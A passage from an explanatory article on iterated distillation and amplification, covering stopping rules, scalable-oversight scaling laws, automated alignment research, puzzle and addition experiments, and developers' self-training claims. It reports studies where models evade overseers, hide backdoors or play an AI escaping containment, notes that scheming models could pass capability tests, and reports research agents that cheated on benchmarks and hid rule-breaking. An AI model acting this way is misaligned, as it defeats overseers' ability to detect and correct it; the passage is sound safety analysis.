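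Past success in vouching for models is also useful only if the next model is similar enough to the earlier ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities won't jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. The paper's approach is to prepare for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful ones for later. A stopping rule could work the same way, with each approval covering only the next few models.

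### Stopping and moving on

A loop also needs a rule for when to move on to harder questions. In the 2018 experiments, for example, the problems became larger once the model reached 85% accuracy. Reaching such a threshold shows that the model is ready for harder problems, which is a reason to continue the loop.

The permutation example shows how easy it is to confuse the two decisions. After round 5, both X_5 and Amp_5 can compute every power up to 63. If the test contains no higher powers, Amp_5 no longer beats X_5, and the loop seems finished. But Amp_5 can also compute powers 64 to 127, which X_5 can't. If engineers add those powers to the test, Amp_5 beats X_5 again, so another round is worthwhile.

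Moving on too early is usually easy to correct. The labels for the harder questions will be poor, and engineers can go back to easier ones. Training one model too many may be much harder to undo if the extra model is misaligned and can hide it.

### When another round is not worth the risk

Even if every round improves the model, there can be a best time to stop. As an invented example, suppose H alone scores 0 out of 100 and each round closes half of the remaining gap to 100. Each round also has a 2% chance of causing an undetected alignment failure, and a failed model is worth 0 whatever its score.

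| Rounds | Measured score | Chance of no failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 98.0% | 49.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 96.0% | 72.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 94.1% | 82.4 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 92.2% | 86.5 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 90.4% | 87.6 |
| 6 | 98.4 | 88.6% | 87.2 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 81.7% | 81.6 |

The expected value is highest after five rounds. If p is the chance of failure per round, another round is worthwhile only if it raises the score by a proportion greater than p/(1 − p), which is about 2.04% here. Round 5 raises it by 3.3% and round 6 by only 1.6%. But the engineers see only the measured score, which keeps rising, so they can't tell from it when they have gone too far.

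The best number of rounds falls as failure gets worse. It is four if a failed model is worth −100, and two if a failed model is worth −1,000. Below about −2,450, even the first round is not worth running. If failure is worth 0, halving the risk per round to 1% adds just one round.

The result also depends on the gains getting smaller. If every round raised the score by 10%, the expected value would grow by 7.8% per round forever, since 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078. After 100 rounds, the chance of no failure would be only 13%. Developers who looked only at expected value would continue until the model had almost certainly failed, so they would also need a limit on the total risk.

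### Measuring the risk of each step

A real calculation would need an estimate of how often oversight fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for one by having language models play four games. In each game, one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to evade it:

- Mafia: five villagers, the overseers, try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
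- Debate: two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges who is right.
- Backdoor Code: a model hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer checks the program for hidden faults.
- Wargames: in a role-play, a model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, the overseer tries to contain it, and a third model decides what happens.

The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an evader, then compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to about a 91% chance of winning.

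Greater general capability helped overseers more than evaders in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code it helped evaders more, but mainly because more capable models produced working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no harder to detect than the ones weaker models produced.

Engels and colleagues then used the ratings to study "nested scalable oversight", in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Let G be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the strongest model, and let a be the evader's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general rating. In the simplest case, where skill at the game rises point for point with the general rating, the chance that all n steps succeed is

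P(n) = [1 + 10^((a + G/n)/400)]^(−n).

With more steps, each overseer faces a smaller gap, G/n, but there are more chances to fail. Suppose G is 800 and the game favours overseers by 400 points, so a = −400. The chance of success is 9% with one step and 25% with two, peaks at 33% with four, and falls to 23% with ten. If neither side has an advantage (a = 0), one step succeeds 0.99% of the time and two steps 0.83%. Smaller steps don't help in this case because an evader only as capable as its overseer already wins half the time.

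Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best when a = 0, and their numerical results gave the same answer when evaders had the advantage. When the game strongly favours overseers, the best number approaches one step for every 174 points of G. They also calculated the best success rate for each game at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
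| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the figure for Debate is hardly better than the figures for the other games. All four rates fall as the gap grows. In three of the games, the best number of steps increased with the gap, but in Backdoor Code two steps were best only within a limited range of gaps, and beyond it one step was best.

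These rates are projections. The researchers measured single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent, though they acknowledged that real steps may affect one another. The 14 models they used spanned only 274 points in general rating, so a gap of 400 lies outside the range they tested. The evaders followed instructions to deceive, and nobody trained one model under another's supervision.

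The overseers in the study also had no copies of a model to delegate subquestions to. If amplification gave an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable evader, then by the formula the best chance of success across a 400-point gap would rise from 9% to 58%, which is a large improvement but still far from safe. To succeed 99% of the time in even one very small step, the overseer would need an advantage of about 800 points.

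The formula gives the best number of steps for reaching a chosen level of capability. It becomes a stopping rule only when someone also sets a maximum acceptable risk. Developers can then stop at the capability level where even the best number of steps would exceed that maximum. Engels and colleagues add that risk accumulates if the process is repeated. If each repetition carries a 2% risk of losing control, the chance of having kept control falls to half after about 34 repetitions.

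### Handing over to AI alignment researchers

Developers could avoid part of this risk by stopping at the first model that can do a particular job. Alignment research is the job recent proposals discuss most, because a model that did it well could help find a safer way to build the next one.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of developing aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The systems must not be scheming (secretly working against their developers), and they must be aligned and effective enough at the key tasks. They must also be "wise", with sound judgment even where there is little to go on. The post argues that deferring would be safest with systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Developers can therefore aim for that minimum capability and avoid going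 far beyond it, because more capable systems are more dangerous.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* suggests testing whether a model has reached that point by asking whether its way of working leads to better conclusions than people would reach. Developers might train it without any data from after 2020, then see whether it makes superhuman forecasts or discovers key results in major fields. These tests measure capability against known answers, so a scheming model could pass them all. Good forecasts also don't show that the model would give honest advice about its own successor.

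*Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets out three conditions for success. People need to be able to evaluate the research, especially where they can't test it by experiment or check it formally. They need to prevent scheming, or get good, safe work even from models that scheme. And they need to provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. The essay argues that the effort is worthwhile despite the many ways it could fail, because designing a safe superintelligence may take an enormous amount of work in a short time, and it seems unwise to count on the alternatives.

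*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* shows how far current AI systems meet the first condition. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures, for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped improving. For all ten failures, the top method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For the seven failures where experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

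Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors contrasted these measurable failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as developing better oversight methods or finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. A handover would depend on that kind of work. Even with benchmarks, the researchers found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The results support giving AI systems well-measured parts of alignment research, but they don't show that a model is ready to decide how to align its successor.

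*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which copies of the current model and human researchers study how to align the next one, with the models gradually doing more of the work. Each stage ends with an "overall safety assessment", a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Developers could stop whenever this probability was too low. Calibrated predictions made with 95% confidence come true 95% of the time, but nobody can check this properly if successful schemers go undetected. Like IDA, the plan must also start with a model that is not scheming, and each step must be small enough for the current model to handle the research.

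Critics object to relying on such a handover. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that companies which plan to use slightly superhuman AI to align a superintelligence are admitting that they can't solve the problem themselves, and are trusting an untried technique to solve a problem of unknown difficulty. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) accepts that some help from AI would be useful, but argues that under full automation, building the final "automated alignment researcher" would be the last alignment work people do. If that system then improves itself without human involvement, its builders need to have aligned it beforehand. After the handover, the training of new models would continue without human supervision, so the AI systems would decide when to stop.

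## What happened when the loop was run on problems with checkable answers?

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop improves a model, using five kinds of puzzle that a computer can solve exactly. They kept the true answers out of the model's training data and used them only to measure what it had learned.

### Five puzzles

Each of the five puzzles came with data, such as a permutation or a network of one-way links. The model, X, could read all of it, but the overseer, H, was a hand-written program that could look up only one small fact at a time. H's rules for splitting questions would solve any of the puzzles inefficiently if H had to keep applying them until no question could be split further.

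| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does x end up after k steps? | Asks about half as many steps, twice | 7,000 |
| Chain of assignments | What is the value of variable x? | Asks for the two variables that define x | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What does f add up to over all strings that match a pattern? | Asks about two patterns with one star fewer | 10,000 |
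| Labelled trees | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Asks for a point on the way to the label, then for the label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Asks for the first stop, then for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

In the assignment puzzle, the data might include a = 3, b = 7, c = f(a, b) and d = f(c, a), where f is a table that turns two numbers from 1 to 8 into a third. To find d, H looks up the definition of d, asks copies of X for the values of c and a, and then looks up f(c, a) in the table. In the largest version, eight variables had fixed values and each of the other 56 depended on two earlier ones.

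The shortest-path puzzle is different because finding the first stop on a route may be as hard as finding the whole route. H deals with this by comparing suggestions:

1. H asks a copy of X for the first stop.
2. H gets a second suggestion, either from another copy of X or by following a random link from x.
3. H looks up whether each suggestion is really one link away from x. If only one is, H returns that one, and if neither is, H returns a random neighbour of x.
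4. If both are, H asks copies of X how far each one is from the destination and returns the closer one.

This is closer to trial and error than to decomposition. A random link will sometimes be better than any X would have suggested, and X can then learn a new route.

The maximum puzzle size started at 8 and grew to 64. A network of size 64, for example, had 64 points and 128 links. Software raised the maximum whenever X predicted the answers in its training data with at least 85% accuracy. Half of the training questions came from puzzles of the current maximum size, and the rest from a range of sizes down to 8.

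The 85% rule measured agreement with the amplified overseer, so a model that had learned the overseer's wrong answers could have moved on to larger puzzles. The researchers excluded cases where H had given up and answered "?". Those answers are easy to predict, and early in training a model could have reached a high score on some puzzles by answering "?" every time.

Supervised learning on the true answers also had to start with small puzzles to learn the task in a reasonable time, so this requirement is not specific to IDA.

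### How it compared with learning from true answers

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the true answers. They tested both methods on new puzzles, a third of size 64, a third of size 8 and a third in between. IDA solved all five kinds of puzzle and needed at most modestly more training steps than training on the true answers. It also used roughly twice as much computation per question.

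Christiano and colleagues had not expected IDA to beat supervised learning, since training on the true answers makes more sense when they are available. IDA is for tasks where nobody has the answers, so the experiment tested how much worse training becomes without them. On these puzzles, it was not much worse.

IDA needed far fewer examples from the expert. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries. If a person took a minute over each query, 24,000 queries would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. At the same pace, even ten million would take about 80 years.

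Using H′, the model that imitates H, saved only H's time, because H′ still had to produce many more answers than H did for X to train on.

Labelled trees and shortest path, the two puzzles with the most complicated rules for splitting questions, also took the most queries. This fits the idea that H's workload depends on how hard a question is to split, not how hard it is to answer, but five puzzles are too few to establish a pattern.

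### Accuracy at each depth

One figure in the 2018 paper plots accuracy on the permutation puzzle during training. It groups problems by depth, the number of times H's rules have to halve the power. Depth 1 covers powers 2 and 3, and depth 5 covers powers 32 to 63. Each depth has one curve for X and another for the amplified system, in which H′ works with copies of X.

The amplified system's accuracy at depth 1 quickly reaches 100%, and X's accuracy on the same powers follows. Then the amplified system's accuracy rises at depth 2, followed by X's, and so on until X learns powers 32 to 63. At every depth, X is less accurate than the amplified system it is learning to imitate. The amplified system is slightly less accurate at each depth than X is one depth below.

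The experiment used only five levels, so these small losses could not compound much, and its success is weak evidence about tasks that need many more levels.

The curves also have a sawtooth shape because the software made the permutations larger whenever X did well enough, and accuracy on the largest ones dropped until X caught up. These drops are not a sign that the loop was unstable.

### What the researchers left out

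Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications, each of which limits what anyone can conclude from the results:

- A program took the place of the human overseer, so nobody tested whether a model could learn the messier way in which people split up real tasks.
- Every puzzle had answers that a computer could work out, which made the experiments cheap and easy to score but unlike the tasks IDA is meant for.
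- X learned by imitation. The researchers suspected that many important applications would instead train a reward model on the amplified overseer's judgments and then use RL.
- The collection of questions already contained the subquestions that H would ask.

The first simplification matters most for the safety argument. H's rules were correct by construction, so the experiments did not test the base case of Christiano's induction, which is that the first overseer is sound. H could also look up true facts in every round, which kept the easiest answers correct no matter how badly X performed.

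### An overseer that makes mistakes

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, set out to remove two of these advantages. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he planned to adapt the 2018 code to RL, make the overseer fail some of the time, and measure how this affected the whole system's failure rate. "Farlamp" stands for "failures in RL-based amplification".

Möhn wanted to know whether IDA needs reliability amplification, Christiano's term for a separate step that makes the amplified system more reliable, such as comparing the answers of several copies. This step takes extra model calls, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training removed enough errors.

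William Saunders contributed his extended version of the 2018 code, and Möhn added a way to insert errors into the overseer's work. Möhn first trained a tiny model on easy versions of the permutation puzzle, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy after about 4,000 training steps. He was encouraged that the averaged copy of X became more reliable than the amplified overseer training it.

In the 2018 figure, X was always the less accurate of the two. The kind of error is a likely reason for the difference. In 2018, H made no mistakes, and the errors in the labels came from questions that were hard for X. Errors inserted at random are more like the slips of a tired overseer, which X may not learn. If so, the result would not carry over to an overseer with a consistent blind spot.

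Möhn thought these experiments gave few insights. His other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his mistakes. The experiments also used supervised learning, as in 2018, so they did not answer the question about RL.

The project ended early. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn explains that Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and that two funds then rejected his grant applications. He left the field in March 2020. He wrote that his results had not been obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he should have spent more time learning the basics of machine learning first. These reasons for stopping don't count against IDA, though the project's results provide little evidence for it.

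### A language model that taught itself longer sums

A later experiment was closer to today's AI systems because it started with a pretrained language model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) had a model solve addition problems by writing out its reasoning, then trained it to give the same answers directly. They modelled the method, SECToR ("Self-Education via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning"), on AlphaZero, with written reasoning in place of tree search, but it has the same two steps as a round of IDA.

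The main experiment used ByT5, a language model with 582 million parameters that reads text one character at a time. At first, it solved only 4% of one-digit sums, even after seeing ten worked examples.

A program therefore first trained the model on correct examples of two skills. In "fast" addition, the model gives the whole answer at once. In "slow" addition, it takes a single step, in which it adds the last digit of each number, writes down the result and states the shorter sum that remains. The program gradually introduced longer numbers and stopped once the model could take the slow step perfectly on numbers one digit longer than any in its training. This happened once training had reached six-digit numbers.

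At that point the model was still poor at fast seven-digit addition, but it could reliably take the slow step. The loop depends on this difference because a slow step turns a seven-digit sum into a six-digit one, which the model can already answer directly. From then on, the model produced all of its own training data.

For example, to add 4,728 and 1,356, the model adds 8 and 6, writes down 4 and carries 1, which leaves 472 + 135 + 1. If it answers this directly with 608, its first guess for the full sum is 6,084. It can also take another slow step, which gives an 8 and leaves 47 + 13. If it then answers 60, its second guess is also 6,084.

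For each new length, the software had the model make five such guesses, after one to five slow steps, and took the majority answer. It then trained the model to give that answer directly. The model could move on to longer numbers when it solved at least 75% of 128 test problems by fast addition and made no mistakes on another 128 with the slow step. Zhang and Parkes required less accuracy from fast addition because their checks were better at catching fast-addition errors than slow-step errors.

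No person judged any of the answers. In IDA's terms, the first overseer was the program with the correct sums. Later, the researchers' software decided when to split a sum and how to combine the guesses, and the model carried out the remaining steps.

### Keeping errors out of the training data

Zhang and Parkes called the build-up of errors from round to round "error avalanching". They noted that language models trained on their own output in earlier work had stopped improving after a few rounds at most.

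Their first protection was the majority vote, which *Co-rewarding* also uses to produce labels. If the model makes a mistake in its fourth slow step, the three earlier guesses are unaffected and can outvote the last two. A mistake in the first step is more serious because all five guesses depend on that step.

The second protection used the fact that a + b equals b + a. The model solved each sum in both orders, and the software discarded the sum if the two answers differed. Fast addition alone would have produced a very large number of wrong labels for the next length. Using only slow steps reduced that number, the majority vote reduced it further, and comparing the two orders reduced it again.

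With the larger model, slow steps followed by this comparison sometimes matched or beat the full procedure with voting. Zhang and Parkes speculated that the slow steps' mistakes were less similar between the two orders, so the comparison caught more of them.

Neither check can catch an error that the model makes consistently. If it always forgot to carry the 1, it would answer 122 instead of 132 for both 47 + 85 and 85 + 47. Five guesses with the same error would also agree, and the wrong sum would enter the training data.

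### Where the loop stopped

The model taught itself to add numbers of 7 to 28 digits, which makes 22 rounds, and failed to complete the round for 29. Zhang and Parkes give the total as 29 in their summary because the final model could also add 29-digit numbers, even though it had not completed a round on them. They tested its fast addition on 100 sums of each length:

| Digits | Correct answers |
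|---|---|
| 1–29 | 98–100% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 31 | 79% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 33 | 26% |
| 34 | 2% |
| 35 or more | 0% |

The model's accuracy on sums of 30-digit numbers had little to do with how many times it had to carry, so it was not just getting the easy ones right.

The stopping point varied between runs. In a second run with the same size of model, true examples went up to five digits, and the model then taught itself sums of up to 21 digits. A smaller model, with 300 million parameters, needed true examples of up to eight digits, then taught itself up to 24 and failed at 25. Zhang and Parkes thought training ended because errors accumulated, and that a larger model or a stricter check might get further. They also said the method wastes a lot of computation, because the model has to work through many slow steps and guesses to produce each round's data.

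### From sums to transit plans

SECToR used less ground truth than the 2018 experiments. In those experiments, H could look up facts about each new permutation, whereas SECToR's language model received no new correct examples after six digits. It did not need them because the rule for adding digits is the same at every length. The model could not have used consistency checks to learn where the arrows lead in a permutation it had never seen, or how many people use a certain bus. For a transit plan, the loop would need both good rules for splitting the question and a supply of new facts.

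Any of the many identities that hold for sums can serve as a check, but fewer such checks exist for judgments about transit. A developer could ask the amplified overseer to compare design A with design B and then B with A, which would catch a habit of favouring whichever design comes first. The test would not catch an overseer who always forgets wheelchair users, because that overseer would reach the same verdict in either order.

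Known answers also let researchers notice when a loop has gone wrong. In the long training run in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and without known answers the run would have looked like a success.

The puzzles are least informative about alignment. A model that adds numbers can fail its user only by getting the sum wrong, so accuracy is the only thing to measure. A model working on a transit plan could get every figure right and still steer H's decision by choosing which figures to show. Neither the 2018 experiments nor SECToR tested for that.

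In a further experiment on checkable puzzles, researchers could give H a consistently faulty rule, such as one that omits the last step for odd powers, and let H and the copies of X look for the fault without access to the true answers. The researchers could then use the true answers to measure how often H and the copies found it. A consistent fault would be a harder test than Möhn's inserted errors and more like the mistakes that a human overseer might pass on.

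## Are today's language models trained this way?

Developers now often give a model extra computation on a problem and then train it on the results, which is the basic pattern of a round of IDA. In much of this work a program checks the answers, so the loop doesn't need the overseer central to Christiano's scheme. An earlier OpenAI project used human judges and followed the scheme more closely.

### Summaries of summaries

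In 2021 a team at OpenAI that included Christiano trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, and described the work in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The model could read only a few pages at once, so software cut each book into short sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised the summaries in groups, repeating this until a single summary remained.

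People wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of the model's summaries. Engineers used the comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. To judge a summary of several chapters, a person read the model's summaries of the parts, so rating one step didn't require reading the whole novel.

This is close to an amplified overseer. The person is H, the summaries of the parts are subanswers from the model, and H's judgment trains the model for the next level up. The researchers described their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

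OpenAI's training lacked two parts of the loop. H never decided how to split a question, because software always cut the text in the same way, and the trained model never replaced the tree of subtasks. In the permutation example, X_3 computes σ^13(1) in a single call, whereas OpenAI's model had to start from section summaries and combine them again for every new book.

People who had read the books rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries earned a 6, about the level of an average human summary, roughly 5% of the time, and a 5 roughly 15% of the time. Working from summaries may explain part of the gap between the model's summaries and human ones. If a lost letter in chapter 2 looks unimportant, the section's summary will leave it out, and a person who reads only summaries can't tell that the letter explains the ending.

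### Longer and shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. A common way to train them on mathematics and programming is to have the model attempt a problem several times, score the final answers with a program, and use RL to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The extra reasoning and repeated attempts are the amplification step, and each improved model makes the next attempts. But this training teaches the model to use its reasoning better rather than to answer without it. Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIRI* that RL also makes the output much longer.

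A training method called SIRI alternates between long and short reasoning. Over 640 training steps, the limit on the length of an attempt falls from 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) to 8,192 and then rises again. An attempt earns 1 point if it reaches the correct answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. The model therefore has to find shorter reasoning for problems it could already solve when the limit is low, and has room to explore again when the limit rises. The lengthening phase resembles amplification and the shortening phase resembles distillation, although the model always keeps some written reasoning.

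The researchers ran three such cycles on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These are the results on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 28.2% | 12,333 |
| One short phase, then one long phase | 42.8% | 10,453 |
| Three cycles, after the last shortening | 40.4% | 7,093 |
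| Three cycles, after the last lengthening | 43.6% | 10,049 |

Repeating the cycle added only 0.8 percentage points to the result of one short and one long phase. The average gain across four mathematics tests was 0.9 points, and it was 1.9 points for a model with 7 billion parameters. If the repeated version also trained for longer, some of these small gains may come from the extra training.

More training can still improve a model that has already had a great deal of it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a programming model built by applying RL to Kimi K3, which had already undergone extensive RL for programming. Cognition reports that scores rose by 4.5 to 5.8 percentage points on four programming tests. However, a long RL run on one model is different from a series of amplification rounds.

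### Models that learn from themselves

Self-distillation is closer to the distillation step in IDA. The teacher is a version of the model that is given extra information, c. Training moves the student's probability of giving answer a to question Q, p(a | Q), towards the teacher's, p(a | Q, c).

Suppose a model is working out σ^13(1), and one possible step is to state that 1 lies on a cycle of length 5. Without help, the model might give that step a probability of 20%. With a worked solution in its input, it might give it 90%. Training raises the unaided probability towards 90%, and after enough examples the model may take such steps without a solution in its input.

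*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) describes an early version from 2021, called context distillation. Text in a model's input made its behaviour better aligned, and training then taught a model to behave that way without the text. In many recent methods, the student writes an attempt and the teacher scores it, because a model can sometimes judge text better than it can write it, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The teacher's extra information may be a correct solution, a demonstration or feedback from the environment, according to *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026).

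The teacher in these methods has more information than the student but is not a more capable model. In IDA the extra information comes from copies of X_n, so it improves as the model does. In self-distillation it often comes from outside the loop, and whoever supplies the solutions or instructions defines what counts as a good answer. With one fixed instruction, progress should end quickly, because the model has nothing more to learn from the teacher once it behaves the same way with and without the instruction.

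The new model helps in the next round only if engineers average it into the teacher or replace the teacher with it.

Models that call copies of themselves are stronger on amplification than on distillation, whereas self-distillation is the opposite. The systems in *Recursive Language Models* and *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* delegate parts of a task to further calls, much as H does. Training could make a model better at delegating, but it would still have to delegate again for every new question. To complete a round of IDA, engineers would also have to train a model to give the final answers without those calls.

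Some developers leave more of the training to the model. Ornith (2026) describes Ornith-1.5, a family of open models that propose new tasks, write scaffolds (the code or instructions that organise a model's work) for them, and produce the attempts for RL. The model therefore chooses the practice questions, which the designers chose in the 2018 experiments, and does some of H's work of organising the solution.

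A loop at the Chinese company MiniMax has less in common with IDA. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports that the model went through more than 100 rounds of analysing failures, changing code, testing the result and keeping or dropping the change. MiniMax claims a 30% improvement on its internal tests. The article does not mention training a new model to reproduce these gains.

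### Deep Cogito

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company that two former Google employees founded in 2024, says it trains its models with IDA. *Cogito v1 Preview* (8 April 2025) introduced five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, trained from existing Llama and Qwen models. In each round, the model uses extra computation to reach a better answer, and training then builds the improvement into its parameters. The company's examples of amplification are written reasoning, checking answers and sampling several of them. The improved model reasons better, which helps it produce better answers in the next round.

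Deep Cogito says it used the method in all subject areas, including those where no program can check the answers. It doesn't say how many rounds it ran, or who or what judged those answers.

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announced four more models on 31 July, with 70 to 671 billion parameters. For the three smaller ones, the main aim was to improve their answers when they write out no reasoning. The company wants a model to anticipate where its own reasoning would lead, an ability it calls "intuition".

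A footnote adds that training on answers without the reasoning behind them is not useful and that a different approach is necessary, but it gives no details of that approach. VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* reports that the company trained the models on their intermediate thoughts. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, the model learned successfully from questions and final answers alone.

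The largest model also received feedback on its reasoning, to discourage digressions. Deep Cogito says this model matched the performance of the 0528 version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with reasoning chains 60% shorter. The company also says it trained eight models, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, for under $3.5 million in total.

Both claims rest on the company's own figures. The $3.5 million includes generating data and running more than a thousand training experiments, but it doesn't include what other companies spent on the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models that Deep Cogito started from. VentureBeat's comparison with the reported $100 million or more for some of OpenAI's models is therefore misleading.

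Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1 on 19 November 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025), doesn't mention IDA, but the copy of the model card that accompanies Unsloth's *cogito 671b v2.1 GGUF* does. The announcement attributes the model's short reasoning to process supervision, or feedback on individual steps. A company chart in The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek* gives the model's average as 4,894 tokens per test question, compared with 9,178 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest in the chart.

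Like the largest v2 model, v2.1 started from a DeepSeek base model of November 2024, so it was not simply v2 with more training. v2 could still have produced training data for v2.1, but Deep Cogito doesn't say whether it did. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) reports that v2.1 was still the company's newest model in August 2026 and that the company uses RL in which a second neural network gives feedback.

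None of these accounts includes a comparison that isolates the loop's effect. For that, Deep Cogito would have to compare one round with several, using the same base model, data and computation. Instead it compared its finished models with other companies' models, which also differ in their data and training methods. Outsiders would have trouble running the test because the European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* entry lists no sources for the data used to turn the DeepSeek model into v2.1.

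Short reasoning chains don't show whether a model was trained this way either, because RL with a length limit can also shorten them. With SIRI, Wen and colleagues used such RL to cut their smaller model's average response length by 43%, and its accuracy rose.

Deep Cogito calls IDA an "alignment strategy", but the results it reports are about capability. The company doesn't describe testing whether a model still tries to do what its users want after several rounds, or using an amplified overseer to inspect the next model. Its v1 announcement presents IDA mainly as a way to stop the overseer's intelligence from limiting the model's. Christiano shared that aim, but his safety argument depends on an overseer that stays ahead of each model it trains. The v2 announcement acknowledges that developers need reliable ways to supervise AI systems much smarter than humans, but doesn't offer any.

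### When users choose the training data

A similar loop can arise without anyone planning it. People publish text that they wrote with a language model, companies collect text from the web, and later models train on it. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, simulated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In Rovers, it plans the work of robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes to their places on a grid with obstacles. Each kind had 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty, and each generation went as follows:

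1. The current model, X_n, attempts every task and writes out its reasoning and a plan.
2. A program called the validator checks the plans, and software discards those that don't work.
3. Software adds the valid solutions to those from earlier generations. If it has several for the same task, it keeps the one with the shortest plan.
4. The researchers train X_n on this collection, which produces X_(n+1).

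After five generations, the average number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban. Later models also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. The models improved without reasoning at much greater length.

To see how much the validator mattered, the researchers also ran the Blocksworld experiment without discarding anything:

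| Generation | Tasks solved with the validator | Tasks solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 79.3 |

More than half of the gain came in the first generation, and even the fifth failed about 85% of the 1,000 tasks. Still, the validator nearly doubled the final result, although the fifth generation trained on only 356 solutions with it, compared with 4,017 without it.

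The researchers tested each model on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, so some of the gain may come from memorization. A model that solves a task no earlier model solved can't be repeating an earlier solution, but it may have been lucky, since every generation gets another try. Distillation also seems to have lost a great deal. The first five models had together solved 356 different tasks, but the model trained on one solution to each of them solved only 154 on average.

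Corrêa and colleagues proved that training on the valid solutions is a form of RL. If every valid attempt earns a reward of 1 and every invalid attempt earns 0, the invalid ones drop out of the REINFORCE update, r × ∇ log p(a | Q). With V valid attempts out of N, this gives

average of r × ∇ log p(a | Q) over all N attempts = (V/N) × average of ∇ log p(a | Q) over the V valid ones.

The average on the right is the change that imitating the valid attempts would make to the model. Both methods therefore move the model in the same direction, but with 52 valid attempts out of 1,000, the RL step is only 5.2% as large as the imitation step. Solutions from earlier generations need an extra weight in the formula because a different model wrote them.

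This matters for safety because, outside the laboratory, the public acts as the validator. If people share a model's answers only when they like them, their preferences become a reward function that nobody wrote down. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this implicit reward is hard to control and could work against a model's safety training. A validator's biases could also build up over the generations. For example, people may be more likely to share answers that agree with them, so each generation would learn to agree a little more. However, when Roe and colleagues trained models by repeated imitation, traits mostly persisted or faded.

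The researchers also looked for model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own output makes rare kinds of output disappear. They saw no clear sign of it in up to ten generations, but they don't know whether filtering prevents it or only delays it.

### Checked answers and judged answers

The methods resemble IDA in different parts of the loop, and they differ most in who or what defines a good answer:

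| Method | What amplifies | What training builds in | Does the new model help next? | Who or what defines a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | H working with copies of X_n | Amp_n's answers, or answers it rates highly | Yes, as H's assistant | H |
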